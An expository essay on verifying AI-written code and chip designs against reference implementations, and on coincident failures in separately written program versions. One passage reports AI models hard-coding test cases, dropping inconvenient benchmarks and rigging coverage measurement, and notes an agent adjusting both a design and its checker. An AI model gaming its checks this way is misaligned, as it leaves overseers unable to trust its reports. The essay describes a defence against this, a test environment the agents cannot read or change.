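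Most of the triggered faults therefore escaped because the tests contained the wrong expected answers. If the researchers had run the same inputs on the reference solutions and compared the outputs, they would have caught every triggered fault, by definition. They tried to improve the expected answers by hiding the faulty code from the AI model and giving it only the task description and inputs that triggered the fault. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average among the tests chosen with mutants, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but did not change among the tests chosen for line or branch coverage.

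These rates are for hard faults in short Python programs, so they do not mean that AI-written tests miss 98% of all bugs. Some of the faults may come from requirements missing from the defective task descriptions.

### Comparing all inputs at once

Formal equivalence checking proves that a design and its reference give the same output for every input, so there is no need to choose which inputs to try. It needs a trusted reference and more computation than simulation does, as *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out.

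For the adder, the tool treats the 16 input bits as unknowns and turns both programs into logical formulas over them. A solver then searches for a counterexample, meaning values of the bits that make the two outputs differ. With the faulty adder, it might return *a* = 128 and *b* = 128, along with the outputs 0 and 255. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the two programs agree on all 65,536 pairs. When a few bits are enough to show that the outputs agree, the solver can rule out every combination of the other bits at once, so it doesn't have to try the pairs one at a time.

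Registers make the proof harder because the output also depends on earlier inputs. If a circuit always finishes after a known number of clock ticks, the tool can include one copy of the circuit's logic for each tick. Otherwise, the tool may have to consider every state the registers could be in, and each extra bit of storage doubles the number of states.

The method works best when the two programs have a similar structure. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) describes comparing two RTL versions of a circuit as one of the easiest kinds of formal verification, which non-specialist designers can do. A C reference usually has a different structure from the RTL design, but the two can still be compared for arithmetic circuits. In *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2016) applied the tool hw-cbmc to a commercial floating-point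 unit from ARM. Multipliers are especially difficult for automatic solvers. Kaivola and Narasimhan's proof in *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating–Point Multiplier* combines automatic checking with theorem proving, in which specialists guide the computer through the argument.

The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale. The engineers concentrated on areas where bugs had escaped detection in earlier processors, including floating-point arithmetic, and compared the RTL design with separately written formal specifications. Bentley reports that they completed more than 10,000 proofs and found over 100 of the 7,855 bugs that the project recorded before manufacture. He believes that no other check would have found about 20 of them before the first chips arrived. One bug, in the multiplier, affected about one in 5 × 10^20 random operand pairs.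 At a billion tests per second, random testing would take about 16,000 years on average to find it.

The tools were far from able to prove the whole chip correct. For a later processor, the Core i7, Intel replaced coverage-driven testing with formal proof for one large component, the execution engine. Kaivola's *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine* reports that this took about twenty person-years of verification work.

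### Proofs for AI-written hardware

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRTL*, used equivalence checking to guide AI models as they wrote RTL designs. Their system starts from a written specification and a reference program in C. It splits the reference into its separate functions and builds the hardware from the bottom up, so each module can rely on smaller ones that have already passed. For each function:

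1. An AI model writes an RTL module and a harness, a short piece of code that gives both versions the same inputs and requires the same outputs.
2. hw-cbmc tries to prove that the module matches the C function.
3. If the proof fails, the tool returns a counterexample. The system cuts this down to the signals that differ, and an AI model writes a correction.
4. The system repeats the check and the correction up to 20 times.

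Li and colleagues tested the system on arithmetic for 16-bit floating-point numbers and for HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format used in a recent AI chip. They ran it 20 times on each of 23 modules, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The first attempt passed in 5% to 95% of runs, depending on the module. After corrections, 15 modules passed in every run, and the lowest pass rate was 70%, for a HiFloat8 adder that spread its work over several clock cycles.

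The counterexamples raised the success rate on one module from 55% of runs to 95%. Splitting the design also helped. When the AI models wrote the 16-bit adder as a single piece, every run failed. The modular version came to about 1,100 lines, and its top-level module passed in all 20 runs.

These designs are small compared with a processor and consist mainly of arithmetic. Complex control logic is left for future work. The designs were also less efficient than those by human engineers. The 16-bit multiplier took up 21% more area than the engineers' version, and signals took 42% longer to pass through it.

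Equivalence checking does not depend on chosen inputs, but its result still depends on the reference and the comparison. Li and colleagues wrote the HiFloat8 references by hand. If they had misread the number format, the system would have produced hardware with the same error and a proof that the two matched. GPT-5 wrote the harnesses, and if one left out an output or excluded some legal inputs, hw-cbmc could report success without having checked them.

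## What happens when AI-written code is checked against a reference that already exists?

Anyone who writes a reference by hand can misread the specification, as could have happened with the 8-bit number format in FormalRTL. Sometimes, though, a reference already exists. A processor for an established instruction set, a compiler for an old language and a translation of a working program all have to match something that other people wrote earlier and have used heavily since. An AI model may still misread the specification when it writes the new version, but it can't introduce that mistake into the reference.

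### A processor from a 219-word document

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent from Verkor, a chip-design startup, that built a small RISC-V processor called VerCore in 12 hours. The agent worked from a 219-word document that specified the basic 32-bit integer instructions plus multiplication, a five-stage pipeline and a 1.6 GHz clock. The document's final requirement was that the agent build a test against Spike, the simulator that is also the reference for Ibex.

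The agent wrote a design proposal, then each module with a small testbench, and then a testbench for the whole processor that runs a compiled program on VerCore and checks its registers and memory accesses against Spike's. The document had specified a "cycle-by-cycle" test, but Spike does not reproduce VerCore's clock cycles. The agent's debugging script compares the register writes in order, regardless of the cycle in which each occurs.

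One bug shows the method at work. A pipelined processor fetches the next instruction before it has finished the current one. If the current one turns out to be a jump, the processor must discard what it has fetched. VerCore failed to do so:

1. The instruction at address 0x2008 was a jump to 0x2020. VerCore had already fetched the instruction at 0x200c.
2. VerCore recognised the jump, but the logic that should have discarded the fetched instruction did not work.
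3. The leftover instruction added a constant to its own address and stored the result, 0x300c, in register x5. The agent's log lists this as write number 3.
4. Spike had gone straight to 0x2020, and its write number 3 put 0x3224 in register x2.

The agent converted the recorded signals into a table, found the write that differed, and worked back through the pipeline to the faulty logic. Its design proposal calls for discarding instructions after a jump, so the error apparently came from writing the code rather than from misunderstanding the rule. Spike has no pipeline, so it could not have the same bug.

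The evidence for the finished processor is weaker. Krishna and colleagues mention many test programs but name only MD5, which computes a checksum, and CoreMark, a speed benchmark. Such programs repeat common instructions many times and aren't designed to test rare combinations. The researchers give no coverage figure and mention no random instruction streams, so it is hard to estimate what the tests missed.

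The agent also wrote the comparison. In its proposal, VerCore suppresses the write signal for register x0, which always holds zero, to keep such writes out of the checker. This is harmless because writing to x0 has no effect, but it means one agent was adjusting both the design and the check. Krishna and colleagues don't report planting a fault to see whether the testbench would detect it.

Spike can't check every requirement either. The document capped the average number of clock ticks per instruction at 1.5. Without that line, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much more slowly, and Spike would have accepted it. No one has manufactured VerCore, as Tom's Hardware points out, so all the evidence comes from simulation.

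### A cheaper processor and a looser comparison

Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, built similar processors, without multiplication, on a single desktop computer. Claude wrote the RTL designs, the testbenches and the comparison code from specifications of 50 to 100 lines. Four runs took two and a half hours and used $9.80 worth of AI. The check had three layers:

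1. Claude first wrote a simple processor that finishes every instruction in one clock tick. It ran 40 standard test programs on this processor and on Spike, and compared how many instructions each had executed. The counts differed by 4,991 on every test, which Hsu attributes to instructions that Spike spends communicating with its host computer.
2. Claude then wrote a five-stage pipelined processor and compared the addresses of its completed instructions with those from the simple processor.
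3. After the tools had turned each design into a network of gates, Claude simulated the gates and compared the addresses again.

Every test passed at every layer. Hsu concludes from the constant difference in the first layer that the simple processor executed the same sequence of instructions as Spike. That doesn't follow, since two runs of the same length can contain different instructions. The other layers compare addresses but not register values, so an addition with a wrong result would go unnoticed unless the program later branched on it.

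The test programs largely make up for this. Each one compares its results with built-in answers and branches to a failure routine if they differ. A wrong value therefore changes the sequence of addresses if the test checks that value. In practice, Hsu's processors were checked mostly against the answers in 40 short programs rather than against Spike.

Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, used a stricter comparison. Under human supervision, their agents developed a simple core into one that executes instructions out of order, up to three at a time. The testbench compared the address and register write of every retired instruction with the results from a Python program written for the project. This comparison could detect wrong values directly, but the Python program lacked Spike's years of use in other projects.

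Official tests can supply the expected results for a much larger processor. In July 2026, Veryl's *Heliodor* announced a multicore processor that runs Linux and was developed almost entirely through Claude Code. It passes all 506 of the official RISC-V compatibility tests that the project ran, whose expected results come from Sail, RISC-V's formal reference. The official suite has no tests for vector instructions or for the features that let one processor host several operating systems, so the project relied on its own tests and on booting Linux for those.

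### A C compiler with GCC as the known-good compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Over two weeks, 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines, at a cost of just under $20,000.

Two correct compilers usually turn the same source code into different machine code, so comparing their output directly would report differences even when both are correct. Only the behaviour of the compiled programs has to match. The agents started with existing test suites, and after reaching a 99% pass rate they moved on to small open-source projects and then to the Linux kernel, where they got stuck. The kernel is one huge program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

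Carlini used GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference so that each agent could work on a different bug. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down the faulty ones. The agents also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

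GCC's job here was to locate faults, and the check itself was whether the kernel worked. A compiler error that left the kernel working could survive. Carlini lists several known shortcomings of the finished compiler:

- The 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 computers came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable file, were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's.
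- Its output was less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- It could not compile every project, and new features often broke old ones.

Regehr (2026) looked for the more dangerous kind of error, in which a compiler silently produces an incorrect program. He used two generators of random C programs, Csmith and YARPGen. YARPGen predicts what each of its programs should print, while Csmith relies on comparing the results from two compilers. In an earlier trial by others, Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

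Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and had another AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, fix the bug, with GCC and LLVM as references. One bug involved the constant `-8u`. In C the `u` makes the number unsigned, so the 32-bit result should be 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as −8. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each generator found no further errors. By the 3/*p* rule, the remaining error rate on programs from either generator is probably below one in 67,000.

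That rate applies only to the part of C that the generators use. In a later essay, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) puts the number of bugs at 34 and argues that the compiler would not have had them if the agents had used the generators from the start. GCC was available throughout the kernel work, but the kernel and the test suites either did not exercise the faulty cases or did so without visible consequences.

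Chris Lattner, the founder of LLVM, judged in a review for Modular that several of the compiler's design choices were aimed at passing tests and that it would not generalise well. Regehr had also thought the compiler might be too specialised to repair. Eleven fixes are evidence against the strongest form of that worry, although he still doesn't consider the compiler a useful prototype for production work.

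One test program contained undefined behaviour, for which the C standard permits any result. Codex tried to "fix" the compiler anyway and went badly wrong, and Regehr had to discard its work. Even with two excellent references, someone had to know where the standard allows different results.

### The old program as the reference

When an AI model translates a program from one language to another, the original program's output can serve as the correct answer for any input. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using this method to move part of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust. Kling directed Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts, and the port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks.

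The ported part reads JavaScript, builds a tree of the program's structure, and turns the tree into simple instructions called bytecode. Kling required both the tree and the bytecode to match the C++ version's exactly. The port caused no regressions in 52,898 tests of JavaScript behaviour or in Ladybird's own 12,461 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript they processed.

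Comparing intermediate results catches errors that might not affect what a web page does, but it also restricts how the new code can be written. The Rust version imitates details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns registers, and Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the team is ready to retire the original. An exact match also preserves the original's bugs. Users often want that during a migration, but it means the comparison can't show whether the original was right.

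Old business software is harder to test because documentation and test data are often missing. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) addresses this for programs moving from COBOL to Java. Both versions run on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the outside systems they normally use. An AI agent searches for inputs that reach new branches of the program. When the search stalls, the agent makes more branches reachable by changing the code in ways meant to keep the two versions equivalent. On a realistic internal program, the tests reached 91.90% of branches, and the Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test.

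The three programs in that work had between 430 and 4,114 lines. The follow-up, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026), uses a 33,429-line program and compares the Java with a surrogate version of the COBOL. Stand-ins and surrogates make testing possible away from the mainframe, but the tests can miss differences that depend on the real environment.

Some projects check the new program with the old program's tests instead of running the two programs side by side. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, an Anthropic-owned tool for running JavaScript, into Rust. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on both versions. Willison (2026), a software developer, considers this crucial to the port's success. However, the tests cover only the cases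 that Bun's developers thought to include.

A heavily used program also comes with realistic inputs. When Amazon Web Services (AWS) replaced the engine that decides who may access what in its cloud, its engineers compared the new engine with the old one on 10^15 samples from production, according to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*. Engineers could test an AI-written translation the same way, though the AWS engine was not one.

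### A reference with proofs

A team can strengthen a reference that has no long history of use by proving statements about it, as Amazon does with Cedar, a language for writing access rules. A mistake in Cedar could let the wrong person into a system. Its engineers write each core component twice. The production version is in Rust and has to be fast. The reference is in Lean, a language that lets them prove statements about the program and have a computer check each step. According to the Lean project, the reference is about a tenth of the size of the production code.

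The proofs cover only the reference. To check the production code against it, the engineers generate random access rules, data and requests, run both versions, and compare the answers. AWS requires this comparison before releasing a new version. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million tests a night. At Lean's figure of 5 microseconds per test, the reference needs just over eight minutes of computing time to run them all.

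*How we built Cedar* reports that work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the component that checks access rules for errors before use. Random testing found 21 more across Cedar, some by comparing code with the reference and others by checking general properties of code that the reference does not cover. Engineers wrote Cedar, so these figures don't measure how often an AI model errs. But a team could check AI-written Rust against the same reference, and the proofs would still hold.

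### What still depends on the test set-up

An established reference largely meets two of the four conditions for trusting a match, because it is probably right and is unlikely to share the new code's errors. The tester still has to make sure that the comparison checks the relevant behaviour and that the stimulus reaches the faults. Hsu's instruction counts show how little a comparison can check even when Spike is available, and the C compiler shows how many faults can remain when the stimulus is too narrow.

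When AI agents write the code, the check must also be protected from them, because they may change the check instead of the code. Regehr has seen AI models write specific test cases into a program's logic, leave out inconvenient benchmarks and rig the measurement of coverage. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) used agents to redesign BOOM, one of the processors in the Dromajo study. They guarded against such behavior by running the tests in an environment that the agents could neither read nor change.

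The agents raised the number of instructions BOOM completes per clock tick by 85%. During development, each version had to run a set of short tests and 128 excerpts from a standard benchmark suite, fewer than 4 billion instructions in total. The full suite has more than 30 trillion. When Cui and colleagues ran it on FPGA-based simulators, a few complex bugs appeared, and the agents needed human guidance to fix them.

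### New functions

An existing reference can't help with a function that nobody has implemented before. Projects that have a reference may also be easier for AI models, since an old standard usually has published implementations for the models to learn from. Some in the chip industry raised this concern about VerCore, because open RISC-V designs may have been in the training data. The Verkor team calls the concern specious. Training on those designs could have made the task easier, but it wouldn't weaken the comparison with Spike.

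Verkor's next report comes closer to new ground. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, describe four designs for which the agent had progressively less to compare with:

| Design | Source of the right answers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption circuit (AES) | an established cryptography library | published examples and about 100,000 random inputs |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | a program the agent wrote with NumPy, an established numerical library | 918,000 inputs |
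| Accelerator for TurboQuant, a recent compression method | existing software for the method, with small differences expected | data from a language model, with short inputs only |
| Network switch that adds up numbers from passing packets | tests the agent wrote from its instructions | about 23,000 packets |

The adder was allowed to treat extremely small numbers as zero, which NumPy normally does not do, so the agent could not use NumPy's answers unchanged. For the accelerator, the agent saved resources by choosing less precise arithmetic than the software used, and the results differed slightly. It had to investigate each difference. Most were acceptable losses of precision, but one came from an exponential formula that was too inaccurate in some situations, so the agent replaced it. A fault that caused only a small error could have been mistaken for rounding.

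The switch already existed and had tests, but the adding function was new. The user described it in detail but inconsistently, generally calling the incoming numbers bf16 but in two places calling them fp16, a different 16-bit format. The bits that mean 1 in bf16 mean 1.875 in fp16. Krishna and colleagues report that the agent built the circuit for bf16, as the user evidently intended. If the agent had chosen fp16 and written its tests to match, it would have had no earlier program to show that the sums were wrong.

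## What does agreement between two separately written programs prove?

When a design and its reference agree on an input, either both are right or both have given the same wrong answer. The scoreboard records a pass either way. For example, if Verkor's agent had built both the switch and its tests for the wrong number format, the scoreboard would still have recorded a pass.

A wrong result that the comparison doesn't flag is an escape. If the scoreboard compares the whole output, an escape on a given input requires both programs to fail and their wrong outputs to be identical:

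P(escape) = P(both fail) × P(same wrong output, given that both fail)

Two programs that agree can both be wrong, and the chance of this depends on whether they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the design and the reference each fail on one input in 1,000. If a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely, a condition called failure independence, both fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how supporters of writing safety-critical software twice relied on this assumption. They proposed running the two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating every match as correct, so nobody would have to work out the right answers.

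Running more tests can't confirm that assumption. If a million random inputs produce no mismatch, the 3/*p* rule implies that the two programs probably disagree on fewer than three inputs in a million. The result doesn't limit how often both programs are wrong in the same way, because those inputs count as passes. Measuring that requires several versions of the program and a trusted source of correct answers.

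### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson published such a measurement in 1986. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program was a simplified part of an anti-missile system. It took radar reflections as points on a plane, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fitted inside a given circle, and determined whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities that another group found in the specification while using it in an earlier experiment.

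Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 yes/no results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of the 241 results differed or if it crashed.

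Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 coincident failures. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the gap in standard deviations, was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% confidence level.

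The published counts also show what could happen if one of these programs served as the reference for another. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Version 7 failed on 71 inputs, and version 12, written at the other university, failed on all 71. If version 12 had been the reference, comparison could have revealed version 7's failures only where the two wrong answers differed.

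Other pairs did much better. Of the 162 pairs with one version from each university, 126 never failed on the same input. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, both versions failed on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with the 0.36 in a million expected if they had failed independently.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the computer's rounding changed the answer in borderline cases. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was 0°. They forgot 180°, which occurs when that point lies between the other two.

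Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry. They found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the mistakes. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version with several faults that other versions shared.

Two programs can contain the same mistake but rarely fail together. The cosine mistake caused more than one version to fail on the same input only eight times. They can also fail together because of different mistakes. For example, one programmer might forget the 180° case, while another compares slopes and treats a vertical line, whose slope is undefined, as not straight. If three points lie on a vertical line and the angle is measured at the middle one, both programs will wrongly answer "no".

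Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in detail and found that different logical errors had caused coincident failures by affecting the same special cases. They concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such failures. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which examined 20 programs from another experiment, also reports that both related and unrelated errors can cause coincident failures.

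If some inputs are simply harder than others, versions will fail together even when their authors work in complete isolation. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of those programs that fail on input *x*. The argument for two versions takes three steps:

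1. Fix an input *x* and draw two programs from the population separately. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. Now pick the input at random as well. The probability that one program fails is the average of θ over the inputs, written E[θ]. The probability that both fail is the average of its square, E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

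If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be E[θ]², where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given input. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the actual probability is E[θ]² plus the variance of θ. That variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

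Suppose half of all programs fail on a difficult 1% of inputs and none fail anywhere else. A random program then fails on a random input with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. They actually both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. If the first program has failed, the input must be in the difficult 1%, so the second program's chance of failing is 50% instead of 0.5%.

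More reliable programs don't necessarily fail more independently. If the difficult inputs make up only 0.01% of the total and half of all programs still fail on them, both programs fail with probability 0.000025. That is a hundredth of the earlier rate, but 10,000 times what it would now be if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee likewise warn against treating a low rate of coincident failure as evidence of independence.

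Their result holds on average over all the pairs that could be drawn, so a particular pair may do better or worse, as the Virginia and Irvine programs did. A new project also cannot look up the size of the correction. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that estimating θ(*x*) for even one input would take many separately written programs.

### Methods with different weak points

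Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose one team uses method A and another uses method B, where a method might be a programming language, an algorithm or a way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(*x*) or θ_B(*x*). For a fixed input, both programs fail with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*), and averaging over the inputs gives:

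P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In that case, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In each row of the following table, a program written by either method fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If the two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input with probability 0.000025 in every row.

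| Where the programs fail | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Half of A's programs and half of B's fail on the same 1% of inputs | 0.0025 | 100 times as high |
| 90% of A's programs fail on one half of that 1% and 10% on the other half; B's rates are reversed | 0.0009 | 36 times as high |
| 0.9% of A's programs fail on each input in one half of all inputs and 0.1% in the other half; B's rates are reversed | 0.000009 | about a third |
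| Half of A's programs fail on one 1% of inputs, and half of B's on a different 1% | 0 | never |

In the second row the methods have opposite weak points, but they still do far worse than independent methods would, because all the failures fall within the same difficult 1%. A negative covariance can at most reduce 0.000025 to zero, while a positive one can raise it a hundredfold or more.

Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in the data from the 1986 experiment. It was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they call that experiment rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They still expect two programs written by different methods to do better than two written by the same method, provided the programs are equally reliable. If method B produces much worse programs than method A, its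 programs may fail so often on the inputs that are difficult for A that two programs written by method A would be the better pair.

### Comparing two programs or voting among three

Because a mismatch doesn't show which program is wrong, a system that compares two programs in service needs a safe way to respond when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures. In the railway system around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

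Systems that have to keep working after an error can run three programs and use whatever answer at least two of them give, which masks a failure of any one program.

| Wrong answers | Two programs compared | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| One program is wrong | mismatch | the right answer wins |
| Two programs are wrong, with different answers | mismatch | no majority |
| Two programs are wrong, with the same answer | escape | the wrong answer wins |

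In their analysis of voting, Eckhardt and Lee count the loss of a majority as a failure because they assume the system has no safe state to fall back on. Co-simulation takes place before release, when a mismatch only leads to an investigation, so the check succeeds even when both programs are wrong, as long as their answers differ.

How often two wrong answers match depends largely on the kind of output. A 32-bit result has more than four billion possible wrong values, so two unrelated mistakes will seldom produce the same one. A match is more likely to come from a shared misreading, as when two authors both drop the ninth bit of the adder's sum. A yes/no output has only one wrong value, so whenever both programs are wrong on the same input, their answers match and the comparison misses the error. Access decisions like Cedar's are yes/no outputs because they either allow or deny a request.

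In the example of the difficult 1%, if the output is yes or no, the two programs are both right on 99.25% of inputs, disagree on 0.5%, and are both wrong on 0.25%. A match lowers the chance that the design is wrong on a given input from one in 200 to about one in 400. If the programs' errors were independent, a match would lower it to about one in 40,000.

The 1,255 coincident failures in the 1986 experiment may not all have been escapes in this sense. Two versions might have been wrong about different items among the 241 results, and comparing all 241 would have revealed that. Comparing only the launch decision would have missed every case in which both versions got it wrong.

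### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA had helped develop N-version programming, the practice of running several versions of a program together. He and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quote and respond to their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

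One objection was that students wrote the programs using a casual development process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson reply that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and that the average failure rate of 0.0007 was much lower than the rates published for UCLA's experiments. They also cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail on the same input. A plausible reason is that test writers overlook the same cases as the programmers.

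Joseph objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They treated a three-version system as failing whenever two versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no usable output has also failed. That is reasonable for an interceptor in service, but for co-simulation the relevant count is Joseph's narrower one, which includes only failures where the wrong outputs match. The choice mattered little for these programs, because the figures did not change when the researchers voted on each of the 241 results separately. This suggests that versions that failed together were usually wrong about at least one result in common.

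The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson respond that different faults can still cause coincident failures, and that the UCLA group published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. They add that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms and required the programs to produce the same intermediate results for comparison. In their view, this made the six designs practically the same, so comparing them was a poor way to find shared faults. Comparing intermediate results can thus push programmers towards similar mistakes as well as similar designs.

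Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, so the strongest evidence comes from a NASA experiment that Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Knight and Kelly were both co-authors. The researchers had 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and ran them on about 920,000 inputs. They also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) rejected it too when they repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

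A more lasting limitation is that the experiment's programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications. Eckhardt and Lee's proof doesn't depend on who writes the programs, but the size of the effect could be quite different for professionals working on large systems.

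### Does a second version still pay?

Even if two versions do not fail independently, comparing them can catch most errors. The average version in the 1986 experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. If one version had served as the design and another, chosen at random, as its reference, the comparison would have exposed more than 98% of the design's failures. Any failures that escaped detection would be among the remaining 2%, and further comparison of the same two programs would not reveal them.

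Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, compared spending a company's money on one exceptionally good program with spending it on several ordinary ones. He concluded that several versions running in parallel are more reliable, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. The 1986 data support his claim about reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a three-version voting system failed about one nineteenth as often as a single version, averaged over all possible combinations. However, some three-version systems were less reliable than some single programs.

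Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as programs improve, but the data conflict on this. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the least reliable versions from the 1986 data. The advantage first fell from 19 times to 7, but it reached 47 times once nine versions were gone. In the NASA data, the advantage mostly shrank as the programs became more reliable. Voting reduced failures 64-fold under conditions where single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only about twofold where they failed on 0.004%. Eckhardt and Lee's formula allows either pattern, because the change in advantage depends on which failures disappear as the programs improve. If the remaining failures are concentrated on a few inputs that most programmers get wrong, a second version adds little.

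Keeping teams apart can also restrict the communication that helps engineers catch errors in the requirements, which both teams would share. Littlewood and colleagues note that Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 airliner because they would have restricted communication between software and system engineers.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure, rather than assume, how strongly failures depend on one another. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. At higher failure rates, developers can measure dependence, but they need many versions of the same program, which were expensive when people had to write them all.

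## Do programs written by AI models fail independently?

AI models can write extra versions of a program cheaply enough for researchers to measure how often separately written versions fail together. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in June 2026, and most of the shared failures came from a single mistake in geometry.

### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

The experiment used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 AI models between them. Each model wrote the missile-interception program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Every agent received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples, and the function that the specification prescribes for comparing decimal numbers. The prompt suggested no algorithm.

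As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the 21 failed attempts, 12 produced no program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and only four produced one that gave a wrong answer.

Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 yes/no results per input with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven versions never failed, 20 failed between 10 and 1,000 times, and one failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

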